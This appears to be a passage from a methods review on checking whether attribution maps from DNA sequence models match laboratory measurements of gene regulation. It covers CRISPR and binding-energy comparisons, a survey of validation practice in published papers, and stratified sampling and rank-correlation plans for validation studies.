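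Finally, a good correlation within each regulatory element doesn't mean that scores from different elements are comparable. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* found that Enformer, a large model from 2021, seemed miscalibrated between promoters, although the reporter measurements might be responsible. Until someone settles this, a biologist should be wary of ranking a letter in one promoter above a letter in another just because its score is higher.

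### Changing DNA where it belongs

CRISPR tools can silence or edit DNA in its own chromosome. In the most common design, CRISPR interference, researchers silence a whole enhancer and measure whether a gene's activity falls. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, which introduced Enformer, reported better predictions of these effects than earlier models. Later work, however, found that such models' predictions depended mostly on promoters and very little on distant enhancers. A faithful map of such a model would show almost no signal at a distant enhancer, even if silencing that enhancer in a cell would shut the gene down.

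AlphaGenome does better. Although it was not trained on CRISPR experiments, its area under the precision-recall curve was within 1 percent of that of a specialised model that was. But it still underestimates the effect of very distant enhancers and has difficulty accounting for those more than 100,000 bases away.

These experiments test the total effect of an enhancer, so they cannot show which of its letters matter. Prime editing, a more precise form of CRISPR, can test the letters individually. *Prime Editing Driven Functional Genomics* describes a 2023 screen that introduced all 2,148 possible single-letter changes (three per base) into a 716-base enhancer near the cancer gene MYC. Edits near transcription factor sites had stronger effects. The screen measured cell growth, which is only an indirect sign of MYC's activity.

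In *Rewriting regulatory DNA to dissect and reprogram gene expression*, Martyn, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) made hundreds of edits in three regulatory elements of two genes, in two cell types, and measured the effects on gene expression itself. The effects of some binding sites depended on where they were in the genome, and computational models had limited success in predicting effect sizes. However, Seitz and colleagues report that ChromBPNet's predictions agreed with these measurements at the PPIF promoter. Because the model seems to be right there, the PPIF promoter is a good place to compare attribution methods.

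Natural genetic differences between people offer a larger sample, also in native chromatin. *ChromBPNet* compared predicted and measured effects for about 500 variants that change how open the chromatin is in blood cell lines. The correlation was 0.76, but it fell to 0.29 when the comparison used the size of each effect without its direction. The higher figure therefore mostly reflects correct predictions of whether each variant opens or closes the chromatin. The lower figure is more relevant to the many attribution maps that show absolute scores.

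Maps have also led to correct predictions in individual cases. For a child with a severe developmental disorder, ChromBPNet predicted that one new mutation reduced chromatin openness by 40 percent in developing neurons, and its map showed the mutation creating a binding site for the repressor NR2F1. In mouse embryos, the mutation abolished the enhancer's activity in the forebrain, hindbrain and eyes. A nearby mutation from the same group of patients, which the model predicted to be harmless, had no effect. The experiment did not test whether NR2F1 causes the loss of activity.

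AlphaGenome's ISM maps similarly recovered a known mechanism in leukaemia, where a small insertion creates a motif for the protein MYB and switches on the gene TAL1, 7,500 bases away. The maps also highlighted a second motif nearby, whose role is unknown. Editing that motif would be a stronger test of the maps than recovering a known mechanism.

### Comparing predictions with binding strength

A third kind of experiment measures how tightly a purified protein binds to DNA. Alexandari and colleagues used such measurements for two yeast proteins, Pho4 and Cbf1, which both recognise CACGTG. The data cover all 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) combinations of the five letters on each side of this core.

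They trained BPNet, a model published in 2021 that predicts binding at single-base resolution, on data from an experiment that mapped where each protein binds yeast DNA in a test tube. They scored each sequence by marginalisation, as Schreiber did, using at least 100 random backgrounds. The scores' correlation with measured binding energy was −0.89 for Pho4 and −0.77 for Cbf1. The correlations are negative because tighter binding means lower energy.

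The model predicted binding energy more accurately than the raw data it learned from. For the 884 Pho4 sequences in both experiments, read counts had a correlation of −0.73 with binding energy, compared with −0.91 for the model's scores. Inserting a sequence into many backgrounds averages out noise and the influence of neighbouring DNA. The model's typical error for Pho4 over all million sequences was 0.2 kilocalories per mole, or a 1.4-fold difference in binding. This was about half the error of three standard motif-finding programs.

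These are the highest correlations in any of the comparisons, but they come from an insertion experiment on the model. Alexandari and colleagues used attribution maps only to confirm that the network had found the expected motif. A map could highlight CACGTG correctly and still assign the wrong importance to the ten letters around it. Summing the attribution over all 16 letters and comparing the total with the binding energy would test the map itself.

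Binding strength also doesn't account for most of what happens in a cell, including the effects of partner proteins and DNA packaging. In the mouse enhancers, Lalanne and colleagues found that estimated binding strength accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in how much individual sites contributed to activity. Even a map that matched binding strength perfectly would therefore be a poor guide to which site to edit.

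*ChromBPNet* compares maps from living cells. For CTCF motifs in liver cells, scores from a model of open chromatin had a correlation above 0.89 with scores from a BPNet model trained on CTCF binding. A standard method that looks for the protein's footprint in the data reached only 0.2. The agreement is encouraging because the two models were trained on different experiments. But the models have similar designs and both sets of scores are attributions, so they could share an error that measuring the effects of mutations would reveal.

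### Telling a wrong model from a wrong map

When a map disagrees with an experiment, the tester should first use the model to predict the result of that experiment. Testing its accuracy on new stretches of the genome can't replace this step, because a model can do well there and still generalise poorly to mutations, a concern that *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* raises. The invented numbers below show the loss of activity from destroying each of five motifs.

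| Motif | Loss in the cell | Loss predicted by the model | Map score | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | The model missed a real site |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | The model relies on a site that does nothing |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | The map missed a site the model uses |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Unclear, because another motif may compensate |

Changing the attribution method can help only with D. B and C need a better model or better data. For E, the tester has to destroy the motif and its likely backup together, in both the model and the cell.

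The audit compared the map with the annotated site but not with how the model's prediction changes when that site is lost. Zhou and colleagues could measure this change by scrambling each SP1 site, keeping its letter counts the same, and running NTv3 again. If most predictions stayed the same even after they also scrambled any other SP1 motifs in the sequence, most of the failures would belong with B.

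With thousands of mutations, correlations can serve the same purpose. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, and a fast attribution method has a correlation of 0.9 with the model's predictions. If the map's errors have nothing to do with the biology, its expected correlation with the measurements is

0.9 × 0.57 = 0.51

Replacing the map with exact ISM would then raise the correlation only from 0.51 to 0.57, so most of the shortfall would come from the model and experimental noise.

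ChromBPNet grew out of an earlier version that had learned an experimental bias along with the biology. The usual test for open chromatin uses an enzyme, Tn5, that prefers to cut at certain DNA sequences, and the earlier model learned these preferences. At one CTCF site, its DeepLIFT map highlighted the motif and many scattered letters around it. The map for a second model, trained only on background DNA to capture Tn5's preferences, highlighted many of the same letters. The first map had therefore accurately shown that the earlier model was partly predicting where Tn5 would cut.

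The uncorrected model even predicted a footprint at GATA1 motifs in a cell line that does not produce GATA proteins. Both the false footprint and the scattered letters disappeared after the researchers modeled the enzyme's preferences in a separate part of the network and removed that part's contribution.

More measurements with Tn5 would not have exposed this error, because the enzyme would have cut the new DNA with the same preferences. A different enzyme, DNase I, provided an independent check. The average distance between the predictions of the Tn5 and DNase models fell from 0.58 to 0.26 after the correction, where 0 means identical predictions.

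## Evidence to require before a scientific claim

The Tn5 researchers caught their error because they compared two enzymes. Most genomics papers that interpret a model offer much weaker evidence.

### What published papers report

Along with their audit of five transcription factors, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They searched Web of Science abstracts for terms about interpretability, genomics and machine learning. Of the papers surveyed, 86 percent used only one interpretation method, and nearly half relied on visually judging whether the output made sense. Only 2.81 percent, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to check the interpretation. Most papers showed one to three successful examples, and the researchers typically didn't report whether they had looked at others.

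Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, extracted these data from the full text of each paper. It followed ten worked examples and reread each paper to correct its answers. One of the researchers then checked 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with the model 98 percent of the time, with 100 percent agreement on the number of methods and 96 percent on the type of validation.

This check supports the 86 percent figure better than the 2.81 percent figure. A random sample of 100 papers would contain only about three with laboratory validation, so the check could easily miss a tendency to overlook such experiments. The search was also broad, since it included "attention mechanism", which is a component of many networks as well as a way to interpret them, and "protein", which brings in papers without any DNA model. But even if the true share of papers with laboratory validation were three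 times as high, more than 90 percent would still have none.

### Guidelines in three tiers

Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines, grouped by how much work they take:

| Effort | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low | Use at least three methods of different types and report how well they agree. Compare the maps with random scores and with maps of shuffled sequences. Choose a numerical measure before looking at the maps. Report its distribution over all test sequences. |
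| Moderate | Remove or keep only the top-ranked positions, and compare the effect with that of random positions. Repeat the tests for different levels of model confidence, base compositions and types of regulatory element. |
| High | Choose laboratory targets at random from the whole range of scores. Include controls, register the targets in advance and report every result. |

They consider the low-effort tier mandatory for any study that reports interpretations. They advise researchers to stop before the higher-effort tiers if the methods produce very different attributions or do little better than random scores.

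Stopping when a map does no better than random scores is sensible, but disagreement between methods is a poor reason to stop. ISM and DeepLIFT should disagree about a sequence with two redundant motif copies, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT may agree just because they satisfy similar axioms. In the audit, low agreement was not limited to particular factors, so stopping at disagreement would have ruled out claims even about CTCF, where the maps found the binding site fairly well. Scrambling the stretches on which the methods disagree would be more useful, because it would test which ones the network uses.

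Zhou and colleagues also argue against relying on laboratory tests alone. They say that experiments cost too much to test more than a handful of predictions per study, and that without computational screening researchers may waste those experiments on unreliable maps. Researchers who test only their most confident predictions also never learn how often the others fail.

Cost is a strong argument for computational tests when the alternative is experiments on mouse embryos, but a weak one when it is reporter assays, which can measure thousands of mutations at once. Selection is a problem at any scale, because if we tested only the 10,000 highest-scoring sites, we would learn nothing about the rest. Computational tests are also necessary to find out whether a failed prediction came from the attribution map or the model.

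### Matching the evidence to the claim

The amount of evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* treats attribution maps as a source of hypotheses and simulated mutations as a way to test what a model has learned. A claim about the cell also needs laboratory evidence. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Claim | Evidence to collect | Result that should stop the work | What the paper may say |
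|---|---|---|---|
| These sites are worth testing | In existing measurements, the map's top sites work more often than sites from a motif scan | The map does no better than the motif scan | "We used DeepLIFT scores to choose 100 sites" |
| The model uses this motif | Scrambling or inserting the motif changes the prediction more than the same edit with control sequences | The effect is no larger than for controls, even after scrambling similar copies too | "Scrambling the motif lowered the model's prediction in 70 percent of sequences" |
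| This motif controls the gene | Editing the motif in cells changes the gene's expression more than control edits do | The effect is no larger than for control edits, even after editing likely backup copies too | "Destroying the motif lowered expression by 40 percent in these cells" |

An attribution map used only to choose which sites to test doesn't have to be faithful, as long as it saves money. Suppose each test costs 500 dollars, and 20 percent of sites chosen by a motif scan work, compared with 30 percent of sites chosen from the map. Using the map cuts the average cost of finding a working site from 2,500 dollars to about 1,670. If both shares were 20 percent, the map would save nothing, even if it looked clean.

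Attribution maps may improve when averaged over several trained networks. *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data* reports that explanations from single models were not very reproducible and that combining models helped.

Differences between training runs also limit what researchers can claim about a model. If six of ten training runs produce networks that depend on a motif, researchers should report six of ten instead of describing only the network with the best attribution map.

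*Machine learning for the prediction of gram-negative bacterial secreted effectors* reviews models that recognise certain proteins secreted by bacteria. It warns that in these models too, the features ranked as important often don't match the biochemical mechanism, and it recommends mutating those features to check.

Naming the protein that acts on a motif takes another experiment, because several related proteins may recognise the same motif. Suppose destroying a GATA motif lowers a gene's expression by 40 percent. A biologist could repeat the edit in cells without GATA1. If expression still fell by 40 percent, some other protein must be acting through the motif. If the edit no longer had any effect, that would be good evidence that GATA1 acts on the motif.

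### Costs and the interpretable alternative

Most of the computational tests need little computing power. Scrambling 1,000 motif copies 20 times each takes 20,000 runs of the network. Training ten networks instead of one takes ten times as much computing power, which is manageable for a small model, but most laboratories could not do this with a model the size of AlphaGenome.

Laboratory costs force researchers to choose between depth and breadth. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* notes that they can make dense sets of mutations only at one place in the genome or a small group of places. A paper about one enhancer therefore doesn't need a genome-wide sample, but it shouldn't make genome-wide claims.

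Some researchers would avoid attribution altogether. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that people should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes an exception for low-stakes uses such as handwriting recognition, where mistakes do no lasting harm, but argues that opaque models are probably never necessary for high-stakes decisions.

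By this standard, choosing sites for a reporter assay is low-stakes, since a bad choice wastes only money and time. Rudin's argument is much stronger for high-stakes uses, such as deciding whether a patient's mutation causes a disease.

For DNA, it is hard to build an interpretable model that is accurate enough. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* explains that a network's first layer learns stable motifs only when the network's design is strongly constrained, and that biologists don't know enough about the mechanisms to build them all into a model. Researchers can still try a simple model first, such as a sum of motif scores with extra terms for pairs of motifs. If it predicts the effects of new mutations as well as the deep network, there is little reason to interpret the deep network.

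An interpretable model would remove the doubt about whether an attribution map is faithful, but the model could still be wrong about the biology. For example, the two-sensor model x₁ − x₂ is fully interpretable, yet it gives weight to the heartbeat.

### A worked validation plan

Suppose a map highlights 1,000 sites, and a paper is going to state what share of them affect gene expression. The researchers edit five sites and confirm all five. If they drew the sites at random and the true share is p, the chance of this result is p⁵. The lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance is 2.5 percent:

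p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.48

Even for a random sample, five out of five is therefore compatible with a true share of only 48 percent. The interval doesn't apply to hand-picked sites. If 90 percent of the 50 highest-scoring sites work but only 20 percent of the other 950 do, the overall share is 23.5 percent. A researcher who tests five of the top 50 still has about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of confirming all five.

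If researchers draw 100 sites at random and confirm 80, the 95 percent confidence interval for the confirmation rate is about 71 to 87 percent. In a smaller study, described in *Classification of human genomic regions based on experimentally determined binding sites*, researchers predicted 13,539 enhancers, chose 50 at random and tested 20 of those 50 in mice. Six of the 20 were active, a rate of 30 percent with an interval of about 12 to 54 percent.

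Simple random sampling puts few tests on the highest-scoring sites, which are often the most interesting. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the sites into tiers by score and drawing at random within each tier:

| Tier | Sites in tier | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Middle scores | 300 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Lowest scores | 600 | 30 | 9 | 30% |

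The researchers confirmed 63 of the 100 sites they tested, but they tested too many high-scoring sites for 63 percent to describe all 1,000. Weighting each tier by its size corrects for this:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.45

The interval is roughly 34 to 56 percent, slightly wider than 100 purely random tests would give, but the researchers also learn how quickly the success rate falls as the score decreases.

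Abascal, Acosta and colleagues (2020), in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, found such a decline when they tested predicted enhancers in mouse embryos. They ranked about 100,000 candidates in each of three tissues by laboratory signals of enhancer activity, then tested 151 from three tiers. Of these, 67 were active in the predicted tissue. The success rate was 60 to 75 percent in the top tier and 20 to 27 percent in the lowest. Even the lowest tier was centred on rank 3,000, so the results provide little evidence about the other 97 percent of the candidates. They also picked candidates with high signals within each tier, so 67 out of 151 is not an estimate of the success rate for the full list.

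The plan also needs negative controls, such as low-scoring copies of the same motifs. Suppose 80 of 100 highlighted sites affect expression, but so do 70 of 100 low-scoring copies. The difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval of about −2 to 22, so the map may be no better than a list of motifs at finding sites that affect expression. In *Sequence signatures extracted from proximal promoters*, researchers tested 12 of about 400 predicted liver enhancers, spread over the whole range of scores, along with five regions that had no predicted activity. They chose these controls by score alone, which avoided picking regions that looked inactive for other reasons.

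A second control is an edit of the same size next to each site, because any edit might slightly disturb the gene.

Finally, the researchers should register their plan before the experiment. It should name the trained model, the attribution method and its baseline, list the sites and controls, and define success, for example as a drop in expression of at least 20 percent. Otherwise, someone could lower the threshold to 10 percent after seeing the results and report more successes. Prediction contests offer similar protection. *Meta‐analysis of massively parallel reporter assays enables prediction of regulatory function* describes one, CAGI5, in which entrants had to predict measurements that the organisers had held back. The organisers later asked only the best groups to predict the size of each effect, so those results don't show how a typical entrant would do.

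### Measuring transfer directly

A validation plan tests one procedure for making attribution maps, on one problem. To find out whether toy benchmarks predict the results of such tests, researchers would have to run the same methods at every step from simulation to the laboratory.

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods for image models in 26 test cases, which combined four datasets, six convolutional networks and two versions of the deletion test. One version removes the most important pixels first and the other removes the least important first. Duan, Li and colleagues called a rank correlation above 0.8 between two test cases strong. The correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and in none of the nine comparisons between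 the two deletion tests.

The rankings hardly changed between networks from late stages of the same training run, but those networks are nearly identical, so this is weak evidence that rankings are stable. Duan and colleagues also combined all 26 cases into one leaderboard, with gradient × input first and deconvolution last. Given how much the rankings varied, the leaderboard is a poor guide to a new dataset. Gevaert and colleagues recommend instead that researchers test methods on their own data, keep a few that clearly beat a baseline such as random scores, and compare those in pairs.

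A study of transfer in genomics could use four steps:

| Step | Sequences | Score each map against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random DNA with planted motifs | The loss of activity from destroying each motif, under the planted rule |
| 2 | Real regions with scrambled backgrounds and the same rule | The same loss, under the same rule |
| 3 | Real regions with real labels | The loss that the trained network predicts |
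| 4 | The regions and networks from step 3 | The loss measured in cells |

The networks should have the same design, input length and number of training examples at every step, and each method should keep the same settings. The researchers would add up the attribution over each motif and correlate these totals with the losses, which gives each method one score per network. They should also score steps 1 and 2 against the network's predictions. Otherwise, a change between steps 2 and 3 could just reflect the switch from scoring against a rule to scoring against a network. Steps 3 and 4 use the same maps, so any difference between them must come from the network's errors about the cell or from the experiment.

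A pilot could take its laboratory data from *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*, though it measures the effects of changing single DNA letters, not whole motifs. The researchers chose elements already known to be active and linked to disease, so the results might not apply to ordinary regions.

The rank correlation between steps 1 and 4 is then

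ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose five methods keep their order except that the top two swap places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which looks excellent. But five methods can appear in only 120 orders, and OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* calculates that five of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.9. Another five give −0.9 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. With five methods, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal falls below the usual limit of 0.05.

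Comparing more methods makes the test more sensitive. According to a table from the University of Washington, the correlation has to exceed 0.738 with eight methods, 0.648 with ten and 0.450 with twenty. But equivalent methods, such as gradient × input and the basic form of LRP on a ReLU network, should count only once, or the correlation will look more certain than it is.

The study also needs several training runs at each step, because retraining the network can change a method's rank. If the rankings from two runs at the same step correlate at only 0.7, we shouldn't expect single runs from different steps to agree much better. A correlation of 0.6 between steps would then suggest good transfer.

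Retraining on one transcription factor's data can't show whether the result holds for others. The audit found large differences between CTCF and SP1, so the study should cover perhaps 20 factors and calculate the correlation separately for each. Ten training runs per factor on each of three training sets would require 600 networks. This is feasible if the networks are small, since Majdandzic and colleagues trained 390.

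A weak rank correlation may not matter in practice if the methods' scores are close together. The study should therefore also report how far the winner of step 1 falls short of the best method. Suppose the winner has a correlation of 0.48 with the laboratory measurements, the best method has 0.51, and the average method has 0.40. Choosing by the toy benchmark would then give a correlation 0.03 below the best method's and 0.08 above what choosing at random would give on average.
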